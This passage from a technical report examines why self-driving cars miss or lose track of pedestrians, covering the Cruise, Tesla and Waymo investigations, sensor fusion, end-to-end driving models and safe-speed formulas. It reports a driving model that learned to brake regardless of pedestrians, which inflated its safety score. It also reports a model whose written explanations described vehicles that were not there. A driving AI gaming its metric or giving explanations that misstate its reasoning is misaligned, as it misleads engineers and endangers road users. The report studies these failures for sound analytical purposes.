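An error in locating the pedestrian contributed to the dragging. Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification did not, because Cruise's software responded to a collision with an unidentified object as it would to one with a pedestrian.

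The reason tracking failed is less clear. A person tumbling over a car roof changes posture far more than a walking pedestrian, and the timing is consistent with deformation as a cause. The separation from the Nissan and the sudden change of speed are equally plausible. Cruise blacked out much of the perception analysis before publication, so outsiders can't tell which mattered most. Exponent found no sensor fault, and neither it nor Koopman identifies darkness as a cause.

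Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* of 2 November 2023 covers 950 systems and the response after the collision. It states that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact" with the woman. But according to the recorded speeds, the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her, and most of the braking came afterwards.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The official investigation most directly concerned with poor visibility is NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

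NHTSA opened its FSD inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, including the fatal one. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concludes that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

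Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is the closest any official document comes to linking glare or dust with the tracking failures described earlier. But the summary does not give separate numbers for lost tracks and missed detections, or a timeline like the one from Tempe, so it is impossible to tell whether the cameras recorded too little information or the software failed to use it.

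NHTSA is examining whether FSD fails to detect that its view has deteriorated and to warn the driver in time. This suspected defect is narrower than a general failure to detect objects in glare, because a car could detect objects badly but still give a prompt warning, or detect most objects and give no warning when it missed one. Tesla estimated that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

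NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. It must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). The inquiry grew from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles, partly because it now includes newer model years.

The next official step was NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise reduced visibility and alert the driver. It also requests video and vehicle logs from each crash, and material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The letter's definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with, so the inquiry will reveal little about normal driving at night.

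In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the analysis as under way. It also reported that on 13 October a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that anything had impaired the cameras' view, so the crash is not yet evidence of a lighting failure.

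### Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026

Occlusion can lead to a collision even when detection seems to work well. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

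The child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA's initial account. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, Waymo says its car detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge". The car braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. The child stood up and walked to the pavement with minor injuries. Waymo called emergency services, and the car moved to the kerb and waited until the police let it leave.

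The NTSB's preliminary findings, which draw on video from the school and the Waymo car, describe the scene slightly differently. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a junction with a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The Waymo car hit her near its front right headlight. In both accounts she emerged from behind a stationary vehicle, but in the NTSB's it was waiting in a queue rather than double-parked.

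If Waymo's account is right, neither detection nor tracking failed, because the sensors had little or nothing to detect before the girl emerged and the car responded quickly once she did. Outsiders can't check how quickly it responded, because Waymo has not said when the software began tracking her, what path it predicted or when the brakes engaged.

Citing its own peer-reviewed model, Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both drivers braked at 7 m/s², the Waymo car would have covered about 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, and the human's car 1.3 metres while slowing from 17 to 14. The 2.3-metre difference takes 0.3 seconds to cover at 17 mph, so the claimed advantage is equivalent to reacting about 0.3 seconds sooner. A computer could plausibly do that, and the lower speed matters because a car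 at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

But the comparison assumes that both drivers are already in the same situation. NHTSA opened its own investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, also expected the investigation to examine the car's behaviour in a school zone. A model of reaction time can't show whether the car was cautious enough, since a careful human might have approached more slowly.

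A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. Even at 16 mph, though, the car would have hit the girl if she had emerged a metre closer to it.

The NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in March 2026, appear to be the latest official information on the Santa Monica collision. In November, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, but it concerns school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and did not result from the collision.

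### What a crash can and cannot establish

A well-documented crash can show that a failure mechanism exists and can injure someone. The Tempe data show that a car on a public road ignored a pedestrian's past movement because its software had changed how it classified her, which an average benchmark score could not reveal. Investigations also find faults outside detection and tracking, such as a mislabelled map or a deliberate delay in braking, that a perception benchmark would not include.

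A car's behavior alone is poor evidence of what caused it. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Land Line reports that the car had stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Without those details, the incident would look like a perception error.

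A few crashes aren't enough to establish how often a mechanism causes harm. Suppose a fleet has one crash of a certain kind in five million miles. If such crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in about 0.9 million miles to one in almost 200 million. After the October 2023 crash, Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate depends on how well the simulations represented real streets, which readers can't check from the recall report.

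Crash investigations also leave out errors that don't lead to a crash, such as when a tracker loses a pedestrian's velocity on an otherwise empty road or recovers it half a second before the car needs it. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car struck something in only two, one of them after the operator had taken over. These numbers are almost no help in estimating how often the software reclassified people and discarded their histories, which would require logs from ordinary drives.

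Companies hold those logs and usually write the first account of a crash. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October 2023, but Cruise did not explain the dragging in those first meetings. Staff intended to let a video show it, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

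Differences in reporting can also make one company look worse than another. A company that records every lost track will find more crashes linked to tracking than one that keeps only a short video of each impact. We therefore can't use the number of known cases to rank Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla, or to tell whether occlusion causes more crashes than glare. Those comparisons would require comparable records of errors, including harmless ones, and the distance each fleet drove in each condition.

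## Can more sensors, end-to-end models or cautious driving make up for these failures?

Extra sensors help most when one fails and another keeps working, as lidar does at night. They help much less with a pedestrian behind a parked van, because the van blocks the view of both cameras and lidar. The car then needs either a view from another position or a lower speed. Models that plan directly from sensor data can learn to slow down near places where a pedestrian could be hidden, but their mistakes are harder to trace.

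### Failures that sensors share

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person only 1% of the time. But if 6% of pedestrians are completely hidden behind vehicles, neither sensor can detect them, and the combined miss rate is 6.2% even if all other misses are independent. A third sensor with the same view would barely reduce it. Radar waves sometimes pass under a vehicle and return from something beyond it, but a pedestrian's echo is weak, so a car can't rely on radar to detect hidden pedestrians.

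Bad weather affects several sensors at once, though not equally. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates fog that degrades the camera images and removes lidar points, especially distant ones. Its simulated rain removes and shifts lidar points, and its snow also adds false ones. Low sun adds glare to the images and a little noise to the lidar data. Night is the only simulated condition that leaves the lidar data unchanged.

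### What fusion adds and where it breaks

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the results. If one sensor fails, the others still supply detections. In *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing*, Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues (2026) describe a race car that combines seven cameras, three lidars and four radars in this way. They warn that errors in timing or alignment can make the software treat detections of different objects as the same object. At the race car's top speed of about 80 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay shifts positions by 8 metres. At 50 km/h the shift is 1.4 metres, which is still enough to mistake one pedestrian for another.

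The tracker accounts for delay by recording when each measurement was taken. It rolls all tracks back to that time, matches the detection to them, and then reapplies the later corrections to bring the tracks up to date.

Other systems combine the sensors' features inside one network before detecting anything. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that common designs of this kind perform much worse when data from one sensor are missing or corrupted. Randomly switching sensors off during training can reduce this loss. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), trained this way, kept 85% of its average precision without cameras and 67% without lidar. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found the same imbalance in another detector, which still performed well with blocked cameras but deteriorated sharply without lidar. These tests show how heavily fused detectors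 depend on lidar, but not how well a detector designed for cameras alone could perform.

Fusion also helps trackers link detections across frames. Teye and colleagues ran their tracker twice on the same boxes, first with lidar features alone and then with camera features added. The tracking score AMOTA rose from 69.8% to 73.2% on nuScenes. The gain was 6.2 points for pedestrians and 7.3 for bicycles, but less than one point for cars and buses. Identity switches hardly changed, falling from 559 to 547.

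An older tracker lost even less without one of its sensors, only 0.28% on KITTI, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Robust Multi-Modality Multi-Object Tracking*. But this test, like the sensor-removal test on nuScenes described earlier, left the detections intact.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors can make driving less safe. Futurism quotes him asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" When Tesla stopped using radar, he said that cameras had become so good that radar only added noise, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He also pointed out that people drive with their eyes. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling lidar expensive and unnecessary.

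Disagreement between sensors is a problem. If two sensors each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, a car that brakes when either one reports a person misses 1%. A car that brakes only when both do misses 19%, but it brakes for fewer false alarms. Removing one sensor ends the disagreement, but the car then misses everything only that sensor could detect.

Disagreements about distance are easier to resolve. Suppose a camera measures a pedestrian's distance as 30 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and lidar measures it as 27 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A Kalman filter weights each measurement by its certainty, which here gives 27.0 metres. *SARFusion* (2026) extends this idea to detection. Its network estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current scene, then chooses camera, lidar or combined features separately for each object.

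Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras alone are reasonable for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers. According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, he argues that the safety of such systems stops improving before it is good enough for fully driverless cars. He adds that other sensors keep working if a leaf covers a camera.

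Both men are defending their companies' products, but Musk's private view is reportedly closer to Dolgov's than his public statements suggest. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), reports that he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would outperform cameras alone, but thought no available radar was good enough.

The night tests described earlier, in which a camera-and-radar detector far outscored a camera-only one, also favour extra sensors. But they don't show that a camera-only car can't be safe enough, and crash records don't settle that question either. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune that the companies' systems can't be compared statistically because they lack comparable safety metrics.

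### Seeing from somewhere else

A camera on a pole at a junction may detect a pedestrian hidden from the car by a van. If the camera detects her 1.5 seconds before she steps out, and the message takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the car gains 1.3 seconds of warning. At 50 km/h, the car travels 18 metres in that time, more than the 13.8 metres it needs to stop when braking at 7 m/s².

In *RISE*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well roadside cameras can track traffic without lidar. Their method follows objects in four overlapping views and uses the cameras' known positions to work out which outlines belong to the same object. If something blocks one view, the others can continue the track. On 20 clips from six junctions, the method reached a multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) of 66.9%.

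That score may be too high, because the reference tracks were the method's own output after people had corrected it. The method also works on completed recordings, so it can use later frames to fill gaps, but a car would need the pedestrian's position immediately.

Delay makes shared positions out of date. In 0.2 seconds a pedestrian walks 0.28 metres, but a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres. If the message includes a time and a velocity, the receiving car can estimate the current position, although the estimate will be wrong if the vehicle has just braked.

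Alignment errors can do as much harm. If a car misjudges its own heading by one degree, a pedestrian reported 50 metres away appears 0.9 metres to one side. The car could then place her in the road when she is on the kerb, or count her as two pedestrians if it has also detected her itself.

Roadside cameras help only where someone has installed them. Other vehicles could fill some of the gaps, but only if they share their data. If one vehicle in ten shares data, and three vehicles can see the hidden pedestrian, the chance that at least one of them reports her is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

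Roadside recordings can also improve tests by including people and vehicles that a car's own cameras miss. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses such recordings to build simulated junctions. When the researchers removed road users that the car's cameras had not captured, the driving scores of two models rose by 0.9 and 1.9 points, while a third model's score fell by 1.8. Simulations based only on a car's recordings may therefore be too easy, but the differences are small and inconsistent.

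### What replaces tracks in an end-to-end model?

An end-to-end model learns to turn sensor data into a planned path. Some still produce something close to tracks. SparseDrive, for example, carries a query for each road user from frame to frame and passes these queries to its planner. Vision-language-action models build on networks trained on images and text. They can output a path, sometimes with a written explanation, without listing the road users around the car. Any record of a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view must then be held in the network's internal features.

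Removing the separate tracker does not solve the problem of hidden road users. In tests reported in *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the end-to-end model SparseDrive had an average precision of zero for road users who returned no lidar or radar points. About 30% of the road users in nuScenes return no points at any given moment. The standard data encourage this failure, because training leaves these road users out and evaluation counts predictions of them as false alarms.

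Papais and colleagues filled in the missing positions, mostly by interpolating between sightings. Training SparseDrive on these labels raised its average precision for hidden road users to only 2.1 out of 100. Adding a component that moves each query forward without using the current image raised it to 12.6, and the complete BeyondSight model reached 24.9. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres.

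On 600 samples in which a hidden road user came close to the car's path, the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08. If these are percentages, as elsewhere in the paper, the difference is about half a collision in 600 plans, which could easily be chance. The road users that BeyondSight remembers can also become ghost tracks, as happens in ordinary trackers.

Those were open-loop tests, which compare a model's plan with a recording without letting the model drive. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran both open-loop and closed-loop tests in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They rebuilt nuScenes streets in simulation and added a pedestrian who emerges from behind a vehicle when the car is 1.1 to 2 seconds away. They then trained three models on examples from a rule-based driver that slows down before reaching the vehicle.

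The table shows closed-loop results in 163 scenes for the original model, the same model after open-loop training, and that model after further closed-loop training. A safe passage means the car got past the crossing point without a collision or other failure.

| Model | Hit the pedestrian | Safe passages |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 35.6% → 74.9% → 12.3% | 59.5% → 22.7% → 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | 43.6% → 9.8% → 4.9% | 15.3% → 42.9% → 85.9% |
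| LAW | 0% → 0% → 1.8% | 0% → 22.7% → 42.3% |

Open-loop training raised AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans in the open-loop test from 26% to 58%, but the model's collision rate doubled when it actually drove. A better open-loop score is therefore weak evidence of safer driving. LAW, the only one of the three that is not a vision-language-action model, originally hit nobody because it barely moved.

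The researchers also tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. The original model passed the dummy safely in one of five runs, and the version with open-loop training did so in four. The version that did best in simulation passed safely in only two. With so few runs, these differences are uncertain.

The most successful version was travelling at 10 km/h when the dummy appeared, compared with 14 km/h for the original. This left it 3.6 seconds to the crossing point instead of 1.9. ReCogDrive had mainly learned from training to approach more slowly. In the simulated open-loop tests, it still braked harder after the pedestrian appeared in only 18.5% of cases.

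### Do the errors disappear?

There is less evidence on poor light, and most of it is open-loop. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) darkened the images given to Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model, to 40% of their normal brightness. Across 1,996 recordings, the model's average path error rose only from 2.00 to 2.06 metres. The error of the model in *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) rose from 0.39 to 0.40 metres under moderate darkening.

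These averages do not show that darkness is harmless, because on most stretches of road a car that continues its recent motion stays close to the recorded path whether or not the model detects a pedestrian. Alpamayo R1 receives that motion as an input. Across all the kinds of image damage tested, its error grew most at stop signals and behind other vehicles, where the model has to respond to what is in the images.

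*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests five driving models in closed loop with heavy image noise, one effect of low light. Adjusting the models while they drove improved every model's driving score. But the test had only ten routes, and the paper reports results from the best available settings for each model, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

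End-to-end models can also fail after perceiving the scene correctly, and better detection alone would not fix those failures. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven models in closed-loop simulation with unfamiliar obstacles and behaviour. In one scene, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects, succeeded on 85% of familiar routes and 58% of unfamiliar ones.

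TransFuser++ and HiP-AD sometimes steered safely around badly parked cars even when they misjudged the cars' direction. SimLingo, which generates text describing its decisions, hit groups of pedestrians walking in the road in 87% of runs, and its text often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

These tests show why end-to-end errors are hard to trace, although they varied the type of scene rather than occlusion or lighting. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the late braking to the software's changing classifications and predicted paths. A similar log from an end-to-end model might be accurate without explaining the model's plan. End-to-end models can still make the same detection and tracking errors, and engineers have less reliable evidence about which one occurred.

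### A safe speed for hidden space

A planner can treat space it can't see as possibly occupied. Let d be the distance to the hidden edge, where someone could step out from behind an obstacle. A car travelling at speed v covers vt during its reaction time t, and v²/(2a) while braking at rate a. To stop before the edge, it needs:

v²/(2a) + vt ≤ d

Multiplying by 2a and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

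v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

For an edge 10 metres ahead, with a = 7 m/s² and t = 0.5 seconds, v = √(12.25 + 140) − 3.5 = 8.8 m/s, or 32 km/h. The car would travel 4.4 metres before braking and 5.6 metres while braking.

| Distance to hidden edge | Dry road, 0.5 s reaction | Dry road, 1 s reaction | Wet road (4 m/s²), 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 km/h | 14 km/h | 17 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 24 km/h | 26 km/h |
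| 20 m | 49 km/h | 40 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 53 km/h | 49 km/h |

Following this rule literally would bring the car almost to a halt beside every parked van, because the limit falls to zero as the edge gets closer. The rule is too strict because a pedestrian also needs time to reach the car's path. If she emerges s metres to the side of that path and moves at speed u, she takes s/u seconds. The car avoids driving into her if it can either stop before the edge or pass it before she arrives. One of these is always possible if the stopping distance is no greater than v × s/u, which gives:

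v ≤ 2a(s/u − t)

With a gap of 1.5 metres and a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the limit on a dry road is 14 × (1.07 − 0.5) = 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. With a gap of one metre, it falls to 11 km/h, so moving over by half a metre more than doubles the safe speed. But a child running at 3 m/s crosses the wider gap in 0.5 seconds, which is the car's reaction time, so no speed guarantees safety. Slowing down can still prevent some collisions and make others less severe, as it might have in Santa Monica.

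A planner can also use earlier observations to reduce the space it treats as occupied. If the area behind a van was empty one second ago, someone walking at 1.4 m/s can be at most 1.4 metres inside it. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) cites several methods that track hidden areas over time.

### The cost of too much caution

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h for 30 metres beside a parked van adds 1.4 seconds to a journey. Twenty vans would add about half a minute, plus the time spent braking and accelerating. Sudden slowing can also surprise the driver behind.

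Safety scores can hide needless braking. Luo and colleagues normally paired each training scene with an otherwise identical one without the pedestrian. When they left out the pedestrian-free scenes, ReCogDrive's share of collision-free plans rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress through empty scenes fell from 67% to 22%. The model had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found a similar problem with comfort scores: the one in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test, strongly favours standing still.

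Unexpected braking is not always a serious hazard. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into sudden slowing in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). But those cars had drivers who could press the accelerator, so the finding may not apply to driverless cars.

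### Can the car tell when its perception has failed?

The safe-speed formula also applies when glare or fog shortens the distance at which the software can detect a pedestrian. If that distance falls from 60 metres to 20, the safe speed on a dry road falls from 92 to 49 km/h. The car will slow down only if a runtime monitor, which checks the system during driving, detects the change.

The NHTSA inquiry covers both Tesla's late or missing visibility warnings and a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, 快科技 reports. That change could lead drivers to miss even a correct warning.

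Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested a different kind of alarm, which goes off when damage to the image changes the model's written explanation. In darkened images, it caught 63.5% of the path changes they classed as unsafe and gave a false alarm in 12.8% of the other cases. Their threshold for "unsafe" was 5 metres, a figure that combines the shifts at all 64 points of the path. Spread evenly, that is a shift of about 0.6 metres (5/√64) at each point, although the paper describes 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes.

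In the dark, 84% of the alarms were correct, largely because more than half of the samples counted as unsafe. If only 1% had been unsafe and the alarm's error rates had stayed the same, about 5% of alarms would have been correct. The method also needs an undamaged copy of each image for comparison, which a moving car doesn't have, and the model takes 8 to 15 seconds per frame. The written explanations can't serve as a warning by themselves, because the model described the road as clear as confidently in damaged images as in undamaged ones.

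In a car with several kinds of sensor, comparing their detections is a more practical check. If lidar repeatedly finds nearby people whom the camera detector misses, the software can give the camera's output less weight and slow the car. This check can't reveal a pedestrian hidden from both sensors, so the planner still has to allow for that possibility when it chooses a speed.
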